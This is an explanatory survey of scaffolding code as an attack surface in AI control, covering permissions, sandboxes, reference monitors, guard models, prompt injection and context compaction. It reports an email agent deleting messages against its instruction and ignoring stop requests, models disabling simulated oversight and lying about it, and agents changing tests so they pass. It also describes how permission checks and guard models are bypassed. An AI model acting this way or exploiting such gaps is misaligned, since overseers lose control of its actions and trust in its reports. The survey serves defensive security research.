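# Scaffolding Code as an Attack Surface in AI Control

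## What is a scaffold, and what does it do in a monitored deployment?

A scaffold is the software that runs a language model in a loop and turns its outputs into actions. The model and scaffold together form an AI agent. The scaffold writes the prompts the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, checks permissions, keeps memory and logs, and confines the code the agent executes. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor each combine a model with a scaffold, and their makers can change either one without changing the other.

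AI control is the part of AI safety that tries to keep a deployment safe even if its model is trying to cause harm. Its measures, such as limits on what an agent may do and programs that monitor it, consist largely of scaffold code, which can have flaws like any other code. Scaffold code therefore makes up much of an agent's attack surface, the set of points where an adversary, including the model itself, can affect the system.

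Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some writers use "scaffold" for what exists before the model starts (its instructions and list of tools) and "harness" for the program that then runs it. This distinction rarely holds in practice, because the program keeps reassembling those instructions and tools as the agent works, so one word can cover both. The layer's outer boundaries are clearer, and Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, places it between the environment (the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent).

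### One request through the loop

"A language model on its own only writes text," according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based mainly on Joshi's own desktop agent. For anything else to happen, a program has to send the model a request, read the reply, carry out the actions it specifies, send back the results and repeat.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a code repository. (A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer.) The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by descriptions of the available tools, any notes that the project's owners have left for agents, the user's request and, later, the history of the session. If that history grows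 too long for the model, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step called context compaction.

The model's reply is text. Part of it is a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. In this case, the tool call contains a command to run the test suite, but the command has not run yet. Joshi treats the reply as "a request, not a decision".

The scaffold now checks the call against its permission rules, which are settings that allow an action, forbid it or require approval first. The developer has allowed test runs, so the scaffold doesn't ask for approval. A call to publish the changed code to the company's shared repository would have paused the loop until a person approved it.

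The command then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. In Joshi's agent, the sandbox is an operating-system profile applied to each command. For the developer's request, it might let the test suite read and write inside the project folder but block network access.

One test fails, with an error about the last day of February. The scaffold attaches this output to the call that produced it and writes both to the log. Several calls can run at the same time and finish out of order, so Joshi requires exactly one result for each call, matched by an identifier.

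In a monitored deployment, a separate program called a monitor, often a second model, reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. The monitor can stop a command if it reads each tool call before the command runs, but if it reads only the log, it can only raise an alarm after the command has run. Here it finds an ordinary test run and raises no alarm.

The scaffold adds the test output to the context and the loop starts again. The model's next three replies contain tool calls to open the file that handles dates, then to change a line, then to rerun the tests. Once the tests pass, the model's reply contains a sentence of explanation and no tool call, which ends the work in the simplest designs. Scaffolds also need a way to end jobs that never reach that point, and Joshi's scaffold stops after about 100 rounds.

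Throughout, the model took in and produced text. Everything it received about the repository, and every effect it had there, went through the scaffold.

In the earlier "agentic workflows", which Liu dates to roughly 2023 and 2024, a developer wrote the sequence of steps by hand and called the model at fixed points. In an agent, the model's output selects the next step, so nobody can list beforehand which commands the program will run. The permission rules, the sandbox and the monitor therefore have to handle any command the model produces.

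### The eight components

Gertler and colleagues divide the scaffold into eight components. Their example is an agent that does research in a web browser, but the components also fit the repair of the failing test.

| Component | What it controls, after Gertler and colleagues | Its job in the repair of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a task, orders its actions and stops | Runs the tests, then reads, edits and reruns; stops when they pass |
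| Context and memory | What information the model receives and what persists between rounds | Supplies the request, the error message and the relevant file |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how model output becomes an action | Offers tools to read a file, edit a file and run a command |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | A project note tells agents to repair the code and leave the tests alone |
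| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, networks, processes and the host computer | Confines the test run to the project folder |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are off limits | Lets tests run freely; asks before publishing code |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and records for diagnosis | Reruns the whole test suite; logs every command and edit |
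| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | Cuts off a test that hangs; resumes after a crash |

Gertler and colleagues listed a component only if it recurred across systems, corresponded to a separate mechanism or way of failing, and could change what the agent can do, how safe it is, how easily others can audit it or what it costs. They offer the list as a starting point. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they leave open whether the same division suits other kinds of work. A monitor has no row of its own and fits best under verification and observability, although a monitor that can block a call also performs some of the permission model's functions.

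The project note in the operational knowledge row asks agents to leave the tests alone, but it is only text in the model's context, and nothing in the software prevents an edit. Gertler and colleagues state that such guidance is not an enforced rule, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. A permission rule that forbids changes to the test files would be one such control. Two deployments can therefore have the same written policy even if one enforces it and the other relies entirely on the model to follow the note.

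### Why a permission failure is not a sandbox failure

Permission rules and sandboxes both restrict what an agent can do. Before a requested action starts, a permission check decides whether it may go ahead. A sandbox limits what the running program can access, regardless of what anyone approved. Product descriptions sometimes group the two into a single "security layer".

Suppose the rules in the repair job allow any command within the project folder, and the agent deletes files that look like leftovers, including a week of the developer's unsaved work. The sandbox worked, since nothing outside the folder changed, but the permission model failed because it allowed a destructive action without requiring approval.

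Now suppose the rules are strict and the developer approves every command by hand. The developer approves a test run, but the test suite contains code of its own, and a flaw in the sandbox lets that code read files elsewhere on the computer. No permission rule could have caught this, because the only request the developer was asked to approve was "run the tests". Gertler and colleagues also note that even the strictest approval rules no longer constrain a process once it has broken out of its isolation.

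The repairs also differ, because a narrower rule would have saved the deleted files but no rule would have closed the hole in the isolation. Some actions fall outside the sandbox altogether. If an agent can change an online database through a tool, a sandbox on the developer's laptop doesn't protect the database; only the permission rules and the database's own limits do. Drawing on the documentation for Claude Code, Gertler and colleagues advise anyone who describes such a system to record separate boundaries for sandboxed commands, file tools and remote services.

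### The same model in two scaffolds

Apart from safety, scaffolds also affect how well agents work. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on 50 programming tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Each task was to implement a feature that the company's engineers had built, in a codebase of about 500,000 lines. A task counted as solved only if all its tests passed. Claude Opus 4.5, then among Anthropic's strongest models, solved 12% of the tasks in Cursor and 2% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

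The sixfold gap is uncertain because it comes from only six successful tasks against one. If the scaffold made no difference and each run were independent, chance would split seven successes at least that unevenly about one time in nine. Repeat runs of the same model in Claude Code scored 6%, 8% and 6%, so a swing of one task is normal. The tests checked only the text of the code changes and never ran the app. The two scaffolds also differed in resource use, averaging 15 minutes and $3.50 per task in Cursor and about 8 minutes and $9.33 in OpenCode.

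Other results from the same experiment make it more likely that the effect is real. Across all 449 individual tests, Opus 4.5 passed 28.1% in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, so the gap does not depend on just five tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 4% and 12% of tasks, depending on the scaffold. But no scaffold was best for every model. GPT-5.1 solved 6% of tasks in OpenCode, 2% in Cursor and none in Codex. These results suggest that the choice of scaffold can change what a fixed model gets done, and that the size of the change depends on which model and scaffold are paired. Liu concludes that a model and its scaffold should be evaluated as a pair, and Gertler and colleagues want published scores to include a record of the scaffold that produced them.

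### Control and monitoring

Common definitions of control are broad. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it acts in unwanted ways. AI control applies this to the harder case of a model that may be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Alignment research tries to prevent misalignment, while AI control looks for ways to keep the deployment safe in case that prevention has failed. Bengio and colleagues call the field nascent.

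Monitoring is older and more general than AI control. Bengio and colleagues describe it as inspecting a system while it runs to find problems with its performance or safety. A monitor can read a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal computations. When something looks wrong, the operator can log it, filter the content, flag it for a person, shut the system down or trigger some other failsafe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that nearly all frontier AI systems have some kind of monitoring, though its rigour varies. It treats control of a system that may try to undermine its controls as a separate and harder problem. A filter that catches most careless mistakes may do much worse against a model that tries to get past it.

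Human approval provides limited protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that decisions often come too fast for a person to review, and that reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands in an hour will probably not read the next one closely.

How much harm a misaligned model could do depends partly on where it runs. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of a deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can access, and what it has authority to do. The scaffold largely determines the AI's access and authority. It also largely determines what the monitor sees, since a monitor usually reads what the scaffold passes to it. The scaffold is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

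### Three causes of trouble

Trouble in a scaffold can start with an outside attacker, with the model itself, or with an ordinary bug or misconfiguration.

An attacker's most distinctive method is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. While repairing the date code, the agent might open the documentation of an outside library in which a stranger has planted a sentence addressed to AI agents. The scaffold copies the page, including that sentence, into the context alongside the developer's request. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks especially hard to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The untrusted material on Joshi's map of a scaffold also includes project files, add-ons, messages from other agents and anything that starts work with nobody present.

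The model can cause trouble without any attacker. In a mild case, it makes a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the code. AI control plans for a more serious case, in which the model's outputs work against the people running it. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

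A scaffold can fail without an adversary, and Joshi's catalogue lists many bugs that show how. When code handles an error on the spot, the work can still be recorded as "completed", so the history looks healthy. In Joshi's own agent, when a connection closed without any signal that the reply was finished, the screen and the log still showed the reply as complete. Joshi checked that agent against a 30-item list and found that 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. Four of the nine items on permissions failed, including one on hiding credentials from the agent's tools and one on marking outside text as data. These proportions are weak evidence about other products, because they come from one scaffold judged only by its builder, and an item failed if any tested part of it did. They do show that a scaffold depends on many small details, and that many of these can be wrong even in software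 examined with unusual care.

The same gap can expose a deployment to all three causes. If a rule meant to allow only test runs actually allows any command, then an injected instruction, a misaligned model and a clumsy but well-meant reply can all get through it. The cause still affects how long the gap is likely to stay harmless, because a clumsy reply would get through only by accident, whereas an attacker can search for the gap. A misaligned model can search for it too, and it is already inside the loop, where it receives the result of every attempt.

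## Why does distrusting the model mean trusting the scaffold?

Operating systems have long had to run programs that might be faulty or hostile, so they place other software between those programs and anything worth protecting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model inside an agent the same way. AI control also does not rely on the model, so its safety too depends on the software around the model.

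### The argument

AI control starts by treating the model as untrusted, which is a weaker assumption than treating it as malicious. The model might be loyal, confused, manipulated by a web page or misaligned from the start, and the system should stay secure in every case. Similarly, an operating system doesn't let a word processor read another user's files, even though the program is probably harmless.

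If nobody can rely on the model's behaviour, something outside the model has to enforce the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places enforcement at the action boundary, the interfaces through which an agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or saves information for later. A user, administrator or developer sets a security policy that forbids certain actions and movements of information, and a reference monitor permits or rejects each requested action according to that policy. A forbidden request does not breach the system's security if the monitor rejects it.

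If the model is not trusted, security depends on the components that restrict it. The paper's trusted computing base consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. "Trusted" means only that security depends on a component, so even badly written code can belong to the base. The monitor may be split into several parts, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, but together they have to catch every relevant action.

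Distrusting the model means trusting the software that enforces limits on it. That software also has to withstand the model, just as an operating system's kernel, its privileged core, has to handle any request that a hostile program sends. The software can be extensive. The trusted base of *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for containing agents that may behave adversarially, includes its own security kernel, three adapters, a subsystem inside the host's operating system and cryptographic code.

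The policy can fail even when the code works, because a correct monitor will still enforce a bad rule. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of their enforcement mechanisms addressed mistakes in the policy. Such mistakes seem to be common. One of the reviewed studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code repositories and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

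### Five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses five principles from older security research to analyse eleven real attacks on agents. Repairing the failing test can illustrate each principle.

| Principle | What it requires | Example in the repair of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | The agent can edit the project folder but cannot open the developer's email |
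| Tamper resistance | Untrusted components cannot alter the trusted computing base | The agent cannot edit its own permission rules |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request, by every route, before it takes effect | A ban on changing tests applies to the editing tool and to commands alike |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information does not reach places the policy forbids | The agent can use a database password but cannot copy it into a public bug report |
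| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | An approval request names the code and its destination, so a hurried developer can spot an error |

Least privilege concerns whether the agent gets the password, and secure information flow concerns what happens to the password afterwards. The usual way to control information flow is to label data and track the labels as a program uses it. This is difficult with language models because they mix all their inputs. Any output might carry traces of the password, so a cautious system has to label every output as sensitive, and the labels soon stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data.

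### Anderson's criteria and rules in a prompt

The reference monitor dates from 1972, when James Anderson described it in a planning study for the US Air Force. He required it to be non-bypassable, so that it checks every access; tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs cannot change it; and verifiable, meaning small and simple enough to be shown correct. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a broader set of design principles in 1975, including least privilege and complete mediation. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still judges the defences of coding agents by these principles.

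Two of Anderson's criteria, complete mediation and tamper resistance, are among the five principles. Verifiability is not a separate principle, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping the trusted base small. Verifiability is hard to achieve for a scaffold that changes often.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's criteria to the defences that agents use today. Rules written only in a system prompt met none of them. Take the instruction to leave the test files alone:

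- It is easy to bypass, because no software enforces it.
- It is open to tampering, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as error messages, project files and web pages, any of which can contradict it.
- Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on how a neural network responds.

Clearer wording may make the model more likely to comply, but it doesn't fix any of these faults. Training a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others received partial credit for resisting bypass and no credit on the other two criteria.

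Defences outside the model can do better. Li and colleagues gave full marks to operating-system sandboxes, formal policy engines and a language for writing rules that software enforces as the agent runs. Those marks apply to types of defence, and a particular product can still implement one badly. Li and colleagues also graded verifiability by whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is an easier test than Anderson's requirement that someone show the mechanism itself is correct. A one-page sandbox policy may rely on a kernel with millions of lines of code to enforce it.

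### Agents measured against operating systems

"Ring 0" is the processor's most privileged level, where an operating system's kernel runs. Li and colleagues use the name because a model's output runs by default with the full authority of the computer's user, even if a stranger's web page prompted it. To find out which protections agents lack, they listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating systems textbooks, then looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and research papers. They left out the model and its context, so their comparison covers the software around the model.

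A list from another field, such as operating systems, can expose gaps that nobody has yet attacked. An operating system has a clock that ordinary programs cannot set, but an agent receives the time as text. In tests, three coding agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, which could undermine any rule that depends on a date. The proposed fix is to have the scaffold supply the time through a channel that the model cannot override.

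Only 11 of the 116 mechanisms had a full counterpart in agents, and 65 were missing. Another 26 were weakened, with protection depending on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypassed. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied. Seven of the full counterparts were ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four were protections, including sandboxing, and all operated at the boundary between the agent and its host. Missing protections inside the agent included limits on resource use, a way to undo a half-finished job, and an activity log that the agent could not rewrite.

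The figure of 65 does not measure danger, because a debugger counts as much as a privilege boundary, and a strong sandbox around the whole agent does not change the verdicts on what is missing inside. "Missing" means only that Li and colleagues found no counterpart. For 84 mechanisms, they based the verdict on their own analysis of documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement.

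Li and colleagues tested 25 others in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) and Google's Gemini CLI, all connected to the same OpenAI model. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what each scaffold would block regardless of the model. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually with five runs per condition. The tests confirmed 16 verdicts, made seven more precise and changed two from "missing" to "weakened". These proportions are a poor guide to the untested mechanisms, because they chose to test mechanisms they could not settle from documentation.

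Several failures came from attaching a check to one tool rather than the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the same change succeeded through another tool when approval prompts were off. With a real model in control, the change went through in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. This violates complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. Enforcing the limit on the process fixes this because the limit then covers every tool.

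A well-behaved model can also hide a missing protection. Two of the three file tools had no check against overwriting somebody else's recent edit, but the model preserved the other edit in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or adding to its end. The results alone would have shown no problem, even though the scaffold had contributed nothing to them. For AI control, the scripted runs are therefore more informative than a record of good outcomes.

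### When a model is the guard

Fixed rules work poorly for instructions such as "do not share sensitive information", because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. Developers therefore sometimes use a second model to judge each action. If its approval is enough to let the action through, that model becomes part of the trusted computing base, which is then probabilistic.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same group, describes a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, leaving 1% open to exploitation. In 100 independent attempts, an adversary would have a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an approach that gets past a guard once may well do so again. But an operator who stops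 the agent after its first refused request gives it little chance to find such an approach, so the guard's value depends partly on how the operator responds to a refusal.

A probabilistic defense can still be useful. Encryption is one example, because cryptographers can bound an attacker's chance of success by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a guard model has no comparable bound. It also lacks a precise specification of what it will refuse and when, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues mention that an agent given a security role might itself evade the policy through reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of the intended goal.

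When *Ring-0 by Default* simulated five kinds of broken or missing reply from the guard models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, both products blocked the action every time. That is sound design, but it doesn't show how often a working guard would approve something harmful, and the researchers chose not to look for such cases. Both guards read text that the agent controlled, so the agent could influence the evidence used to judge it.

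*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes keeping models and classifiers outside the trusted base and putting only predictable enforcement code inside it. This works if a model or classifier used as a guard can only add refusals to a set of fixed rules, because the rules still apply when the guard wrongly approves something. But if the guard's approval authorises the action, the enforcement code will carry out the guard's mistakes, and the guard is part of the trusted base even if the design places it outside.

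### Would a robust model be enough?

One alternative is to train models to resist manipulation and behave well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that this training can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort, slow agents down and sometimes block legitimate work. A capable model may also understand a request well enough to tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one, which a simple rule often can't do.

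The paper replies that a model should not be the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model has to infer what the user authorised. Its behaviour can also vary between runs or change when an adversary alters its input. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust, but attackers repeatedly found ways around their defences, and this pattern has continued with language models.

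Ambiguity is a problem for policies too, since someone has to translate the user's request into rules. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one bug report. A strict policy would let the agent only open that report and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions have to change, by which time the agent may already have read untrusted text. Systems that generate policies automatically usually have a language model write them and don't verify the result, so they still rely partly on a model.

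The reply about unpredictable behaviour is stronger. AI control also has another reason to reject the objection, because it plans for the case where training has failed. A robust model still helps by making dangerous requests rarer, which gives the scaffold fewer chances to fail. But it doesn't make those requests any easier to stop, and some critics doubt that any scaffold could contain a sufficiently capable model.

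### From outside attackers to an untrusted model

Most of the evidence on agent security concerns prompt injection by outsiders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses these attacks, but says that its requirements apply equally when a forbidden action comes from an error or a misaligned objective. This is largely right for permission checks and sandboxes, because a hijacked model and a misaligned one can exploit the same gaps. The scripted runs in *Ring-0 by Default* support this directly, because the gaps they exposed did not depend on any model's intentions.

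*Kairos* (2026) goes further and assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial. It treats only the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer as trusted, and assumes that the model's provider is not colluding with the attacker. Under those assumptions, every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whatever the agent does, so they also cover a misaligned model. They do not ensure that the monitor decides correctly, and the agent may try to mislead it about an action's purpose.

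Defences that only restrict the influence of outside text transfer much less well to AI control. *Secure-CUA* (2026) protects agents that operate websites and applications by separating trusted content from untrusted content. On a shopping site, it trusts the site's own buttons and labels but not the customer reviews. It also counts the model's parameters as part of the trusted computing base. Trusting the model is reasonable if the danger is a malicious review, but a misaligned model could cause harm without reading any malicious text.

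Published attack success rates, the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful effect, can mislead for the same reason. Suppose planted instructions cause a model to attempt a harmful action 10% of the time, and the scaffold fails to stop half of those attempts. The attack success rate is 5%. If the model would attempt the action without planted instructions, the relevant figure is 50%.

*The Same Zero* (2026) argues that identical attack success rates, even rates of zero, can imply different guarantees, depending on where the protection comes from. If the rate is zero because the model ignored every planted instruction, it is not evidence about how the system would fare against a model that is itself the adversary. A zero that comes from an enforced rule is more likely to hold against such a model. One system in Rashidi's review used a strict policy to cut attackers' success rate from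 74.6% to 0%, but its developers assumed that nobody had compromised the enforcement software, which a misaligned model might try to do.

An outside attacker often has to write an attack in advance without seeing the agent's full context, whereas a misaligned model is already inside the agent's loop and may have hours to work. Outsiders have other advantages, such as servers and accounts they set up beforehand. Evidence about outside attacks is therefore more useful for finding gaps in scaffolds than for predicting how often a misaligned model would exploit them.

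### Is scaffold security overlooked?

By late 2026, the field as a whole no longer overlooks scaffold security, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls model robustness the dominant viewpoint among researchers. Christodorescu and colleagues had written in 2025 that most work on agent safety lacked the perspective of systems security.

Rashidi's 39 papers all concern the layer that carries out agents' actions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on agent security and its engineering foundations, 31 of them from 2025. More papers followed in 2026, including *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, which matches 11 defences to 24 categories of attack and presents none of the defences as new. The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents that year, and professional hackers demonstrated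 vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that changed what a model wrote without crossing a security boundary.

The claim that work on robustness dominates may still be true, since both reviews largely excluded research on models alone and so can't be used to compare the size of the two literatures. They do show that attention to scaffolds is uneven. In the review by Chen and colleagues, 17 of the 50 papers dealt with hostile content reaching the agent, while two dealt with the supply chain of tools and add-ons. Of 12 defence systems, 11 controlled the use of tools, two addressed containment while the agent runs, and none protected the agent's stored memory.

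Rashidi found only one paper whose main subject was the scaffold. It compared five scaffolds running the same model on 33 cybersecurity challenges, so it measured what they helped the model accomplish rather than how well they contained it. No paper in the review compared an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark, so an operator deciding which to strengthen first has little direct evidence.

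## Can the prompts and context that a scaffold supplies undo safety instructions?

A scaffold can undo a safety instruction in a prompt by adding a passage that works against it, or by dropping it while shortening a long history (compaction). Many deployments rely on such instructions even though no software enforces them. The first failure happened to the chatbot Grok in 2025, and the second seems to have happened to an email agent in 2026. Four studies from 2026 examine how often compaction removes rules and what agents do without them.

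### How a scaffold builds what the model reads

A chat program displays separate messages, but the model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A chat template, a short program that usually comes with the model, joins the messages into that sequence. It also inserts markers that show where each message starts and whether it came from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to give these sources different weight.

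The scaffold supplies this sequence anew each round, so it has to include any safety instruction every time, with markers that identify it as an instruction. The model may give less weight to the project note's instruction to leave the tests alone if the scaffold labels it as tool output, and more weight to a stranger's sentence if the scaffold pastes it into the system prompt.

A faulty or tampered chat template can cause either problem in every conversation. It could leave out the system prompt, mislabel it as user text, or add instructions that the operator never wrote. None of this would change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so an operator who verifies only the weights of a downloaded model would miss it. The template therefore needs the same checks.

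System prompts can also be small programs. xAI publishes its Grok prompts as files in Jinja, a template language that can insert or omit passages depending on settings. To work out what the model received, a reviewer needs to know the settings and what other code adds later, as well as what the file contains.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI traced this to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say who had made the change or how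 that person had avoided review.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot, which was live for 16 hours, had restored a set of outdated instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI then tested the instructions separately and blamed three passages, which instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

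xAI found that these passages led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to give an engaging reply, though none of them mentioned Hitler or told Grok to ignore a safety rule. The line about tone also made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The scaffold in effect gave strangers' posts more influence over Grok, even if it labelled them correctly.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported. KEYT, a California broadcaster, reported that xAI froze the bot's account on X while people could still use Grok in a private tab, which fits a fault in one product's instructions. Still, both explanations are the company's own, and "independent" is probably too strong. The model had to respond to those instructions as it did, and another model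 might have responded differently.

Mandatory review of prompt changes addresses the May incident, but a review limited to the prompt file could miss a change like July's, which came through other code. Catching that kind of change would require comparing the final text sent to the model before and after each update.

### What compaction does to a long session

Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, can remove instructions without anyone changing the prompt or the code. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that scaffolds usually trigger compaction when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The model doing the work usually writes the summary. Scaffolds differ in what they keep word for word, which may include the system prompt, the latest messages or the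 files in use.

Some systems compact much earlier, because models often get less accurate as their context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact some kinds of work at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. A job that runs for hours may therefore be compacted many times.

The summariser has to predict what the agent will need later. In *Slipstream*'s tests on coding and web research, about 90% of the failures that compaction caused were omissions, and most of the rest were distortions. In one case, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summariser changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Such errors produce no warning, because every later step is based on the summary and looks consistent with it.

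### The OpenClaw email incident

In a February 2026 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent with access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and kept going while she sent messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

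Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it does not explain everything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why her later messages failed to stop the agent. A stop control in the scaffold would not have depended on the model reading and obeying a message.

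Afterwards, according to TechBriefly, the agent saved a rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without explicit approval. A saved rule may outlast the conversation, but it works only if the scaffold puts it back in the context and the model follows it.

### How often do rules disappear?

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules survive compaction. They compacted 20 sets of agent instructions from public code repositories, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt that Claude Code uses. The prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. With a target of half the original length, 53% of the safety rules survived one round. After five rounds, each with a 50% target, only 10% survived.

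Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, did no better, keeping 45% of the rules after one round. Two smaller OpenAI models kept 48% and 52%. Tighter length limits made the losses worse. Sonnet kept 24% of the rules when it had to cut the text to a tenth of its length in one step.

The measurements can both understate and overstate the loss of rules. An automated test counted a rule as preserved if its key words remained, but people who checked a sample were stricter, because a rule can keep its key words and lose an important qualifier. The experiment also compacted the instruction files themselves, whereas a scaffold that reloads those files from disk after each compaction would not lose their rules this way.

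Salle and colleagues looked at what people ask for in practice. They sampled 44 real coding sessions that included at least one compaction and used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given beforehand. A second model judged whether the next summary kept each one. It found that 81% survived, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
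| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what not to do or touch) | 36.8% |

The summaries dropped working instructions and prohibitions about six times as often as feature requirements. With a model from another company as judge, the measured overall loss was 24.5% rather than 19%, so the exact rates are uncertain. Neither the 81% nor the 53% survival rate is a general rate for agents, and the two are hard to compare because the researchers compacted different kinds of text by different amounts.

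Losses can build up over a long job. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a piece of software from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so there was no obvious way to recover a lost rule.

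Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the prompt explicitly asked all three to keep constraints. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need to know what is forbidden to do that.

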